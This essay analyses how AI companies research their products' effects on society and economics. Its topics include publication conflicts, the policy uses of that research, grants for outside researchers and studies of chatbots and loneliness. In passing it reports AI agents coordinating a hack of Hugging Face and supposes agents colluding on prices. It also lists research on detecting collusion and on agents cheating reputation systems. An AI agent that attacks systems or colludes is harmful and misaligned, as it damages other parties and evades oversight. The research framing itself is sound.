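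The reporter, Hayden Field, was less sure that this would last. The team's work needs Anthropic's approval. Field also pointed out that the company was under political pressure. The Trump administration had banned federal agencies from buying "woke AI", and its AI adviser, David Sacks, was a critic of Anthropic. An unwelcome report could worsen the company's relationship with the administration. Public relations staff stayed with Field throughout the visit and refused to let her see the team's desks. Such restrictions are common at technology companies, but they show that the company controls reporters' access to the team.

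A better test than anyone's confidence is whether Anthropic has published findings that hurt it. It has published several embarrassing ones, though most cost it little:

| Finding | Why it cost Anthropic little |
|---|---|
| Safety filters missed a network of spam accounts | Anthropic had removed the accounts, and it strengthened its monitoring |
| Claude 2.0 treated people differently by age, race and gender | Anthropic did not allow customers to use it for such decisions |
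| Claude lost money running a shop | The shop was a small experiment |
| People with a weaker Claude model got worse deals without noticing | The finding is also a reason to pay for the stronger model |
| Managers at Anthropic hired fewer people because of AI | Employers may take it as evidence that the product saves labour |

Publishing these failures was still better than hiding them, and other companies can learn from them. It would be harder for Anthropic to publish evidence that a popular feature makes people lonely or dependent while it is still selling that feature. It doesn't appear to have published anything like that. Despite its economists' complaints, OpenAI came closer with its MIT trial on loneliness and emotional dependence.

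This gap isn't evidence that Anthropic is hiding something. Miles McCain, who built Clio, told Field that the team has to guess at the real effects on society from usage data. If the team can't measure a harm, it has no findings about that harm to suppress.

When Anthropic launched the institute, it kept the Public Policy team, which promotes the company's positions to governments, as a separate organisation under its own head. If that separation holds, the institute's economists are less likely to end up in the position Cunningham described. But Jack Clark, the co-founder who leads the institute, has a large personal interest in Anthropic's success, and nobody outside the company would know if he decided not to publish something.

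Anthropic (2026) says it wrote the institute's research agenda with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company working for humanity's long-term benefit. The agenda includes uncomfortable questions, such as whether relying on AI weakens critical thinking, and whether companies and governments could slow the spread of AI in particular industries. Anthropic states that the institute "will shape the decisions Anthropic makes". Neither the agenda nor the launch announcement mentions a right for staff to publish a paper that the company's leaders oppose.

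Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, spoke openly about the conflict of interest at a Harvard forum in September 2026. He said he wants economics to help the company understand the "public benefit versus commercial trade-offs" in its decisions (*Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI*, The Harvard Crimson, 2026). For example, his team is studying whether Anthropic can steer its technology towards helping workers instead of replacing them, though he doesn't yet know if this is possible. He also said he expects AI to widen inequality, because the people adopting it tend to be better paid and more skilled.

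An economist who had to stick to good news probably wouldn't say that in public. But Anthropic could weigh a trade-off without publishing it. Suppose McCrory's team found that a new product would earn $1 billion and eliminate 20,000 jobs. An internal memo might persuade Anthropic to change the product, or it might change nothing. Outsiders could tell which had happened only if Anthropic published the estimate and what it decided to do.

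### How can a company influence research without blocking it?

Most of a company's influence over what its researchers publish doesn't require banning a paper. Suppose a company completes 20 studies, ten favourable to its products and ten unfavourable. It publishes all the favourable ones and four of the unfavourable ones, and says the other six need more work. Outsiders then see 14 accurate studies, 71% of which are favourable.

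A company can also influence which questions researchers choose to study. Google's sensitive-topics review applied before research began, so a scientist who expected months of meetings with lawyers could choose another subject without anyone having to reject the first. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team says executives rarely assign its projects, which reduces this risk. But the researchers still know what their employer sells, and may avoid some questions without being asked to.

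Controlling data has a similar effect. Only OpenAI's staff and the partners it approves can search ChatGPT conversations for signs of dependence, so if OpenAI chooses not to look, nobody else easily can.

Delay matters because models change quickly. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was coming. OpenAI had published a similar document weeks after releasing its Deep Research tool. A societal study delayed by six months may describe a model that few people still use, and the company can then truthfully say that it has moved on to a newer one.

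Framing is harder to judge because a favourable emphasis may also be correct. At an OpenAI forum, Chatterji and three other economists argued that wide use of AI doesn't automatically lead to immediate job losses. Most of the evidence so far supports them. It would be more of a problem if OpenAI's economists could say this freely but needed several managers' approval to state the opposite conclusion.

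Career concerns may be the strongest influence on what researchers publish. Researchers at these companies often earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and may own stock worth millions, so a paper that damages the company can also cost them money. Leaving can be difficult too. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) reports that noncompete agreements barred some DeepMind employees from working for a competitor for up to a year after they left. Google defended the agreements as standard.

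These pressures make it hard to know whom to believe. People who resign may have grievances, while people who stay have a financial interest in the company's reputation. That is a reason to prefer evidence such as drafts, dates and data over either group's general impressions.

### What would protect the researchers?

The most direct safeguard is a contractual right to publish. A contract might give the company 60 days to remove private data and trade secrets, but not let it block a paper because of its conclusions. If the company disagreed with the paper, it could publish a reply. Under such a rule, Dean could have listed the research he thought the "Stochastic Parrots" paper had missed, and readers could have judged for themselves. It's unclear whether any of the three companies gives its researchers this right.

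Preregistration means publicly recording a study's question and methods before collecting the data. If the company in the earlier example had registered all 20 studies, outsiders could see that six were missing and ask why. The company would also find it harder to change its analysis after seeing an awkward result. Preregistration works well for experiments, such as the trial of ChatGPT and loneliness, but less well for systems like Clio, which researchers often use to find things they weren't expecting. Individual company studies may be preregistered, but it is again unclear whether any of the three companies requires it.

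The companies do more to involve outsiders and release data:

| Company | Outside co-authors | Researchers with university posts | Data or tests released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Universities and the Cooperative AI Foundation, on multi-agent risks | Unclear | Data from the Habermas Machine experiments |
| OpenAI | MIT on emotional use, Harvard on how people use ChatGPT | Part-time economists in residence | 220 of the 1,320 GDPval tasks |
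| Anthropic | The Collective Intelligence Project, on the public's constitution | Anton Korinek, on leave from the University of Virginia | Economic Index data and the questions from its discrimination test |

Outside co-authors can help protect a paper from company control, as the Google case showed. Bender didn't work for Google, so it couldn't order her to withdraw the paper, and she gave a copy to MIT Technology Review. She had tenure, a permanent university job, but still wouldn't name her Google co-authors because she feared what might happen to them. The paper also drew on published research. If it had depended on Google's private data, the company could have stopped it by cutting off access.

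Researchers who also hold a university post have somewhere to go after a dispute with the company. According to OpenAI, its economists in residence lead their own work, and one of them, Annie Liang, is a professor at Northwestern. Hitzig is due to become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, according to the university's page *Zoë Hitzig*. Such people can probably object more freely than someone whose whole career is at one company. But they still have a reason to stay on good terms with the company if they want to keep using its data.

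When a company releases data, other people can check its results and study questions it didn't ask. They can't correct for data the company never released, and some data should stay private, such as a person's letter to her landlord.

Clark wants to go further and take some of these decisions away from companies. In a June 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*), a host asked him whether such an unrepresentative group of researchers should decide what the public hears about AI. Clark replied that they shouldn't be the only ones deciding, and that the law should eventually require AI companies to disclose information. Such a law would work best for things a company already measures, such as test results and usage figures. Writing a law that makes a company start a study it would prefer not to do would be much harder.

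## Has company research shaped government policy?

Economists in Washington have cited research by Anthropic and OpenAI, but mostly as background to arguments that would have been much the same without it. Economists writing for the International Monetary Fund went further and based a global estimate on records of how people use Claude. In Congress, the sponsors of a bill on AI and jobs cited a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive rather than a study.

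A study can be cited in a policy document, used in a government's analysis, or change a decision, and some of these are much stronger forms of influence than others. Suppose a labour ministry is writing a report about office clerks. It cites OpenAI's exposure study if it mentions the study in the introduction. It uses the study if it multiplies the exposure scores by the number of clerks to estimate how many will need retraining, because different scores would give a different estimate. The study changes a decision if the ministry then moves $50 million of training money from builders to clerks because of that estimate. This last kind of influence is the hardest to prove, since the ministry may already have wanted to move the money and looked for a study to justify it.

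### What do officials cite?

The president's economic advisers devoted a chapter of their 2026 annual report to AI. *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2026) includes one sentence on a finding from the Anthropic Economic Index, that people in Israel and Singapore use Claude the most per person. The chapter does not cite OpenAI's exposure study. Its estimates of AI's effect on GDP, which range from about 1% to more than 45%, come from academics, banks and consultancies. Its data on the growth of computing power and the length of tasks AI can do come from the research groups Epoch AI and METR. The main thing the advisers took from OpenAI was a sales forecast.

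The policies in the chapter are faster permits for data centres, tax breaks for investment, more energy production and less regulation. The advisers support them with the administration's own plans and estimates, and none of the policies depends on how people use Claude. The advisers also largely exclude from their analysis the effects of AGI, which concern Anthropic and Google DeepMind most.

A citation of company research can be weak evidence that the research shaped policy. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), an earlier version of much of the same text, cites in a footnote Google DeepMind's announcement of its approach to AGI safety, which covers harm from interacting agents. The advisers cite the announcement only to show that Google wants to build AGI.

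*What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cites Anthropic's first usage study and OpenAI's exposure study in one footnote, alongside two academic studies. The footnote supports the point that AI can do many valuable tasks or may soon be able to. It describes all four studies as comparing job tasks with assumptions about what AI could do. That description fits OpenAI's study, but Anthropic's measured what people were already doing with AI. The academic studies would have supported the same point without the company studies.

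In the speech, Barr favored holding interest rates steady for some time, citing inflation of about 3%, the effects of tariffs, and a stabilizing job market. He also described three possible futures, including a "jobless boom" in which AI replaces workers very quickly. These resemble Anthropic's economic scenarios, but Barr had already used scenarios in a May 2025 speech, months before Anthropic published its first list of policies for different scenarios.

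*Generative AI* (Egan, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, examines British job advertisements using an academic measure of AI exposure from 2021, which the Department for Education had already matched to British occupations. It found that new online vacancies in the most exposed jobs had fallen by almost 40% since mid-2022, more than twice as much as in the least exposed. The blog doesn't give the Bank's official views, and the post cites no research by Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Officials can evidently find a substitute for a company's exposure scores, though it is much harder to find one for its usage data.

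### An IMF estimate built on Claude conversations

*Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (Fan and Nguyen, 2026) estimates the value of the working time AI saves, using five rounds of the Anthropic Economic Index, each with about a million Claude conversations. Nguyen is an economist at the IMF, and Fan was at the World Bank when they wrote the paper.

Anthropic's data include estimates of how long a task takes with and without AI. Modifying software, for example, takes about 3.5 hours without AI and 18 minutes with it, which saves 3.24 hours. If a programmer earns $50 an hour, the labour saved is worth $162. Fan and Nguyen used each country's own wages to estimate total savings of $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of the combined GDP of 86 countries. GDP would not necessarily rise by that amount, because someone who saves an hour may spend it serving another client or taking a longer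 break.

The total depends heavily on Claude's share of the market. Suppose Claude handles 2% of all AI conversations, so that each one in the data stands for 50. If the real share is 4%, each stands for 25, and the estimate falls by half. Under different scaling assumptions, the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. The time savings are also uncertain because they come from a model rather than from timing people at work. Fan and Nguyen's checks on them moved the total much less, to between $2.5 trillion and $2.9 trillion.

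Fan and Nguyen also measured whether AI use is concentrated in well-paid occupations. On their index, 0 means use is neutral between high-paid and low-paid work, and a value near 1 means almost all the gains arise in a small professional group. The United States scored 0.49 and Tanzania 0.98. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the index fell in 53 of 110 countries. This might mean that AI was spreading to lower-paid work, but they point out that it might also mean Anthropic was attracting a wider range of customers. The data cover one company's chat product, exclude business use through its programming interface, and include nothing from China, where Anthropic doesn't operate.

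This is the clearest case of official economists using company research, because they could not have made the estimate without Anthropic's data. Government surveys measure whether firms use AI, but can't show which tasks people use it for. The same paper merely cites OpenAI's exposure study.

Even so, the estimate is not the IMF's position. The IMF publishes working papers as research in progress, to encourage debate, and states that the views are the authors' own. The paper could lead a finance minister to change a budget, but publication alone doesn't show that this has happened.

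### Safety and deliberation

The UK's AI Security Institute has run large experiments on how models persuade people, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have run their own, but this overlap doesn't show that any of them influenced another's questions or methods. Credit is also hard to assign. If a government safety report cited the work on multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues, Google DeepMind could claim only part of the influence, since most of the authors worked elsewhere.

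A parliament or council that used the Habermas Machine would be a much clearer case of company research shaping policy. According to Palomo Hernández, only the designers had tested it by October 2025, though a public body may have tried it since. The virtual citizens' assembly of 2023 was the designers' own experiment, so it doesn't count as government use.

### Amodei's forecast and the jobs bill

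Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* on November 5, 2025. The bill would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs and other effects on jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and the department would publish the results.

Axios' *Hawley and Warner introduce AI jobs bill* (2025) reports that the senators cited Dario Amodei's warning that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. In a press release from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), Hawley said "experts" thought AI could raise unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Print & Promo Marketing's *Bipartisan Bill Seeks Transparency on AI-Driven Job Losses* reports that Amodei had given the same range on television. Hawley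 didn't name the experts and may have had others in mind, but the match suggests that he was citing a company executive's forecast as expert opinion.

Anthropic's later research is more cautious. In the economic model it published in 2026, unemployment reaches nearly 12% by 2030 in the extreme scenario but stays within its historical range in the milder ones, according to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. The senators couldn't have used these results in 2025. Amodei may still turn out to be right, but his predictions aren't a reliable guide to what Anthropic's economists have found so far.

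Warner's main argument for the bill was that Congress lacks good data, so the bill didn't need much research behind it. An alarming forecast can lead to better evidence even if the forecast is wrong. The bill's layoff reports could still mislead, because each employer would decide which layoffs to attribute to AI. A company that had hired too many people might prefer to blame AI, while one worried about its reputation might blame weak sales. The Senate referred the bill to a committee, and introducing a bill doesn't by itself change policy.

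One way to separate the influence of research from that of lobbying and publicity is to check whether a policy contains something that only the research could have supplied. A retraining programme that chose occupations by their scores in OpenAI's study would pass this test, but the jobs bill and the White House's policies do not. Faster permits and tax breaks for data centres would help AI companies a great deal, and companies may have argued for them in private. If so, their influence came through lobbying and had little to do with their studies of work and society.

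### What policies do the companies propose?

In October 2025, Anthropic published a list of policy ideas for different economic scenarios, including taxes on automation, and warned that these were not necessarily its own positions. By June 2026, it had positions of its own. In its *Economic Policy Framework*, Anthropic (2026) sorts proposals by how badly AI disrupts work:

| Situation | Main proposals |
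|---|---|
| About 5% unemployment, with rapid changes in the work people do | Investment accounts for all Americans, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for firms that retain and redeploy workers |
| About 10% unemployment | Longer unemployment benefits, payments to people whose benefits have run out, rules on how quickly firms can displace workers |
| The link between work and income breaks | New taxes, and perhaps a basic income, sovereign wealth funds or shared ownership of companies |

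Anthropic's condition for the rules on displacement is that they apply to every company, since one that slowed down alone would lose customers to those that didn't. It also wants the government to set up a small unit to track AI's effects, and to require AI companies, including itself, to report how people use their products and what happens to workers. Its reason is that data from a single company "cannot tell the whole story".

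Anthropic's own research plays a small part in the framework. Its data on Claude usage and its study of the labour market support the argument that governments should prepare, but the evidence on what they should do comes mostly from outside evaluations. One example is wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. Claude usage data can't show whether it works, and the outside evidence is encouraging in the United States but less so in Canada and Germany.

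Some of the proposals also follow earlier government action. The federal government had already created investment accounts for newborns, which Anthropic wants to extend to adults. The framework's call for reporting can't have inspired the jobs bill, which came seven months earlier.

Google DeepMind's researchers have also proposed policies. *Economic Policy for AGI* (Jacobs and Imas, 2026), from the DeepMind Institute, judges eleven policies by their feasibility, how well they would hold up in different futures, and their effects on people's welfare and power over their own lives. A technical paper with the same title compares 24 policies and recommends building on a negative income tax, which pays money to people with low incomes. For example, if the government guaranteed $12,000 a year and reduced the payment by 50 cents for every dollar earned, someone earning $10,000 would get $7,000,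 and payments would stop once earnings reached $24,000.

The technical paper's evaluation used an automated system of several AI agents, which can compare many policies quickly but can't show how real people would respond to a negative income tax. Researchers would need a trial to learn that. The institute's essays are not Google's official view, so they commit Google to less than Anthropic's framework commits Anthropic.

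### Do companies supply the evidence or set the terms?

The favourable reading is that companies give governments evidence nobody else has. Anthropic has offered to help outside economists analyse its Index data, and Fan and Nguyen used the data to find, among other unflattering results, that virtually all the gains from AI in Uganda and Cambodia go to a small group of professionals. If Anthropic had kept its data private, governments would know much less about who uses AI and for what. Compulsory reporting would reduce Anthropic's influence, because officials could compare its figures with its competitors'.

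On a less favourable reading, companies can shape policy without publishing false numbers, because they decide what is easy to measure. Claude conversations show which tasks people bring to AI, but not layoffs. Fan and Nguyen could therefore put a value on the time AI saves, but they left out job losses and lower wages and referred readers to other studies. A minister who reads only their paper will learn that AI saves labour worth $2.7 trillion, but will see no comparable figure for the harm.

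Companies can also influence how governments define the problem. Anthropic writes that the central challenge is to share the gains from AI widely. That is a reasonable goal, but it assumes rapid progress in AI and leaves governments to deal with the consequences. A legislator might first ask whether employers should automate certain jobs at all. Anthropic accepts that governments may need to slow the displacement of workers, but only at around 10% unemployment, a level the United States reached in 2009 after the financial crisis. If Congress adopted that threshold, it would accept an AI company's judgment of how much unemployment justifies restricting the use of AI.

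The investment accounts raise a similar problem, because Anthropic suggests that shares in AI companies could help fund them. This would spread the wealth but would also give millions of voters a financial reason to oppose rules that lower those companies' profits.

Research and advocacy are also not clearly separated at Anthropic, even though its Public Policy team is separate from the Anthropic Institute. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the web version of the framework, the company says it will develop its views on the most severe scenario through the Institute, with policymakers and outside researchers. The Institute's economists could therefore both measure AI's effects and help choose the policies their employer promotes.

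Companies also organise some of the forums where officials hear about AI. Anthropic announced symposia with Georgetown University and the London School of Economics to bring policymakers and researchers together. Curi quotes the DeepMind Institute's leaders as saying they created it because society needs broad debate to reach a consensus. Whoever runs such a forum can choose which questions come first. In June 2026, Korinek gave a keynote at the Bank of England (*Transformative AI*, 2026) that listed the Anthropic Institute among his affiliations, with a disclaimer that the views were his own. The invitation suggests that the bank wanted to hear his views, not that it agreed with them.

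Several officials have not adopted the companies' framing. The White House's advisers set AGI aside, Barr thought the evidence so far best fitted gradual adoption, and Egan used an academic measure. The risk is greater when officials want to know what people do with AI, because they then depend on the data a company chooses to release. Governments could reduce that dependence by requiring all large AI companies to report usage in the same categories, including business use.

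## Should this research be done inside companies or outside them?

Outsiders would struggle to do some of this research without companies' usage data, unreleased models and control over their products. But companies have reasons to avoid unfavorable findings, and none of them can fully see what happens when its agents deal with a rival's. Outside researchers with access to company data could combine many of the advantages of working inside and outside companies. So far they have had little access, and the largest recent fund for work on interacting agents is small compared with other AI safety funding.

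### What can insiders do that outsiders can't?

OpenAI's study of emotional use of ChatGPT depended on the company's own data. Phang and colleagues identified people whose voice use put them among ChatGPT's top 1,000 users on a given day, then followed about 6,000 heavy users for three months. They also surveyed users within ChatGPT and linked the answers to their accounts. An outsider could not have identified the heaviest users or checked survey answers against users' behaviour.

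Insiders can also test a model before its public release, as Google DeepMind did when it tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation, and they can change the product. An outsider who finds that a chatbot's tone encourages dependence can publish a paper, but an employee can ask colleagues to change the tone for some users and see whether that helps.

Donors can pay for outside researchers' computing power and salaries, but they can't buy ChatGPT's conversation records. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes an attempt to put outside alignment research on a more equal footing with the leading companies. $52 million of the grant depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

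### What do companies miss?

The people with the best evidence of harm often work for the company that would suffer from publishing it. Strauss and colleagues point out that detailed records can reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation, which could help someone sue. Competition is another reason for secrecy. *Clio Privacy Preserving Insights into Real World AI Use*, which introduced Anthropic's analysis tool, acknowledges that usage data could tell competitors about a company's customers, which discourages companies from releasing it even when the public would benefit.

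Even a well-intentioned company would see only part of a market. Suppose a traveller's Claude agent negotiates with a hotel's Gemini agent. Anthropic might have records of Claude's instructions and reasoning, and Google might have the same for Gemini. If hotel prices rise across the city, neither company can easily tell whether the agents are colluding, because neither knows what the other's agents were trying to do. The companies could pool their records, but that would raise the worries about trade secrets and antitrust law that Delaney and colleagues describe.

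An outside researcher can pay for access to both models, run the negotiation in a testbed and record everything the agents write. This is still only an experiment, and it is limited to models already on sale, but it covers both sides of the negotiation.

Outsiders can also investigate real incidents. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions one in which OpenAI's agents spent several days coordinating a hack of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of the lab Redwood Research helped investigate it independently. An investigator who works for neither company has an obvious advantage when one company's agents attack another.

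### The $10 million call

Google DeepMind itself argues for outside research, saying that "No single lab can solve multi-agent safety alone." On June 11, its *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced a call for proposals worth up to $10 million. The company's partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with support from Google's charitable arm, Google.org.

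The full agenda, in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, has four priority areas:

| Area | Example of a question or project |
|---|---|
| Sandboxes and testbeds | Build a realistic setting where many advanced agents interact over a long period |
| The science of agent networks | How do a group's abilities change as it grows? |
| Agent infrastructure | Can agents cheat a system that tracks their reputations? |
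| Oversight and control | Can an observer detect collusion from part of the agents' messages? |

The agenda especially emphasizes testbeds because researchers need realistic ones to make progress in the other areas. It also covers the question of how far simulation results apply to real deployments. This uncertainty is the main weakness of testbeds like Melting Pot and Concordia.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers one- or two-year projects up to $300,000, or up to $1 million if they are more ambitious. The total funding would cover ten projects at $1 million or 33 at $300,000. Companies may take part but can't lead a project. Reviewers consider whether commercial interests are likely to solve the problem anyway, which should favour questions like the one about hotel prices.

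Applications closed on August 8, and the organisers expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026. No announcement seems to have appeared by early December.

Research funded this way isn't completely independent of Google, because the funders consider applications jointly and whichever of them pays for a project may add its own conditions. The published terms don't offer researchers Google's usage data or unreleased models. The agenda invites proposals to use data from real deployments to make testbeds more realistic, but applicants would have to get that data themselves.

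### Is $10 million a lot?

The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants up to December 2024, worth about $3 million in total. The funded work included a Melting Pot contest and research on how agents develop cooperative norms. The foundation also supports doctoral students, but its *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* no longer covers tuition or living costs. It offers $7,000 a year for conferences and computing, so students need other funding for the rest.

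The call is small compared with overall AI safety funding. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, about a hundred times the value of the call. Its grant to Resolution alone is 16 times the value of the call. Governments and companies also jointly fund alignment research. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes a £27 million programme, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

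These comparisons slightly understate the funding for work on interacting agents, because some comes from other programmes. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes Scaling Trust, a programme of nearly £50 million for helping agents coordinate securely. Much of that money pays for tools, such as secure protocols, rather than for studying how groups of agents go wrong. On the societal side, UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000 each, at most £4 million in total, for protecting things like hospitals and financial markets from AI-related risks.

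More money might not produce much more research right away. Coefficient Giving says AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. If that is also true of multi-agent safety, training researchers may matter as much as increasing funding.

### Anthropic's economic grants

Anthropic now offers far more for outside research on the economy than the partners offer for multi-agent safety, but it started small. In 2025 it planned 20 to 50 grants of up to $50,000 each, or at most $2.5 million in total, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. Anthropic also offered $5,000 of credit for using Claude and asked researchers to share their findings within six months.

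In July 2026, Anthropic announced a $200 million fund. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) says most projects should cost $5–30 million and that the fund won't directly pay for anything below $1 million. Anthropic had found it hard to manage many small grants. Larger grants can fund large trials, including ones that randomly vary how firms or teams introduce AI, which could show whether AI causes firms to hire fewer people. But a doctoral student with a good $30,000 idea would now have to seek funding elsewhere.

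Anthropic also chose the fund's five priorities, which include retraining, income support and giving workers a stake in AI's profits. They focus much more on how workers, employers and governments could adapt to AI than on what an AI company should change. The fund accepts ambitious proposals on other subjects, so its first awards will show how much outsiders can influence what it supports.

### What happened when Anthropic shared its data?

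Funding doesn't give outside researchers access to users' conversations with AI models. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude usage through Anthropic Insights, the system formerly called Clio. The groups were Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic chose them for their expertise and because it already knew them and trusted them to handle problems in a pilot project.

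Each group wrote its own questions, such as what task a person was working on. Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per group, and the researchers received only categories and totals. The agreements let Anthropic review the work for privacy, safety, confidential information and accuracy, but otherwise the researchers could publish findings that were inconvenient for the company.

Anthropic reports some early results. The Stanford group found that people delegated work with serious consequences in over half of conversations, whereas earlier research suggested that people keep such work for themselves. The Oxford group found that people were more positive in conversations where Claude was warm, though cheerful people may also bring out a warmer Claude. METR's preliminary results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

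Anthropic published the same aggregate data the researchers received. It had removed or edited 2–3% of the categories in each study, mainly ones that described how people got around Claude's safeguards.

The pilot also had problems. Anthropic's own staff can rewrite a question many times over several weeks, but repeating the privacy review for every revision by the outside groups would have taken too long. So the groups tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. It contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked on it gave misleading results on the real data. Anthropic removed one of the Oxford group's questions because its wording had probably misled Claude.

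Some limits come from the pilot's design. It left out business customers, so it couldn't show much about the agents that companies build on Claude. Each study drew a new random sample, so researchers couldn't follow the same people over time. The categories are also a poor guide to how common a harm is, which is often what outsiders most want to know. To protect privacy, Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of people in a category, which will make rare uses harder to see.

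Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and is still deciding whether it can expand it. As long as access is voluntary, a company can also end that access after an embarrassing result.

### Should companies have to share more?

Strauss and colleagues propose giving different people different levels of access to company data. For high-risk uses of AI, companies would provide records of events, records of how the system produced its outputs, and information about the model, such as its version and known limitations. Researchers could then link a harmful pattern to a particular version of a model.

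Vetted university researchers would get limited samples. Accredited auditors would see more but would have to sign confidentiality agreements. Regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies already collect much of this information to monitor their products, so Strauss and colleagues think sharing it would require little extra work. Anthropic's experience suggests this is too optimistic, since checking the data for privacy took a lot of staff time even with three partners.

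To protect users, the event records would use differential privacy, which means adding small random errors so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's data are included. A typical error of around 20 barely matters if the true number of conversations about a subject is 10,000, but it makes the result nearly useless if the true number is 15. The method is therefore much less useful for studying rare harms than common behaviour.

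Even aggregate figures can reveal more than a company intended. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations, where 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium. If the company hides the "high" category because it is too small, anyone can work out that it contains one conversation. That does no harm by itself, but the same reasoning could expose one of the few people who discussed an illness.

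Companies also fear that shared records will end up in court. Strauss and colleagues therefore want "safe harbours", legal protection for companies that share data and for researchers who study them. They compare this to banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and protects them from lawsuits over reports made in good faith. The comparison fits sharing data with regulators better than sharing it with researchers, because banks' reports are confidential and researchers need to publish.

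If the protection for companies that share data is too broad, a company could share evidence of a harm it already knew about and escape responsibility for it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues against blanket immunity for people who test AI systems. To be protected, testers would have to show that they had followed agreed rules. Companies could promise now, without waiting for a law, not to retaliate against such testers or suspend their accounts. A similar condition for companies would protect them when they share data but leave them liable for the harm the data reveal.

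### Does heavy chatbot use make people lonelier?

Researchers can learn a lot about AI's societal effects without a company's help. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Software blocked more than 30 assistants. Most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, not companionship.

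Loneliness fell by 0.1 standard deviations more in the two-week group, roughly enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to the 46th. People in that group also met others in person more often, and some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment, though about three in ten participants didn't answer that survey. The effect is small, and people who knew they were giving up AI may have made more of an effort to see friends. But unlike OpenAI's trial with MIT, the study compared using AI with not using it.

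The evidence about *heavy* use is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found no link between how much time people said they spent with AI each day and how much they benefited from giving it up. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) reports that heavier users in the MIT trial ended up lonelier and more dependent, though loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

Studies of AI companions also differ. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed up 439 people and linked sustained companionship to lower well-being, but it didn't assign people to use a chatbot, so it can't show which causes which.

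Aggregate data like Anthropic's would help only a little. An outsider could use it to estimate how often people mention loneliness and to see how Claude responds, but not to find out whether the same person came back lonelier a month later.

Records linked to individual accounts, shared with each person's consent, would help much more. If the harm is concentrated among the heaviest 1% of users, a random sample of 625 people would include only about six of them. A company could invite 625 people from that group, and outside researchers could ask a randomly chosen half to cut down their use. The company could also show some participants reminders to take a break, which no outsider can do. The researchers would need to register their plan in advance and keep the right to publish whatever they found.

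Part of this is already possible without the company's permission. In the follow-up to Zhao and colleagues' experiment, 326 participants chose to share records of their own ChatGPT use.
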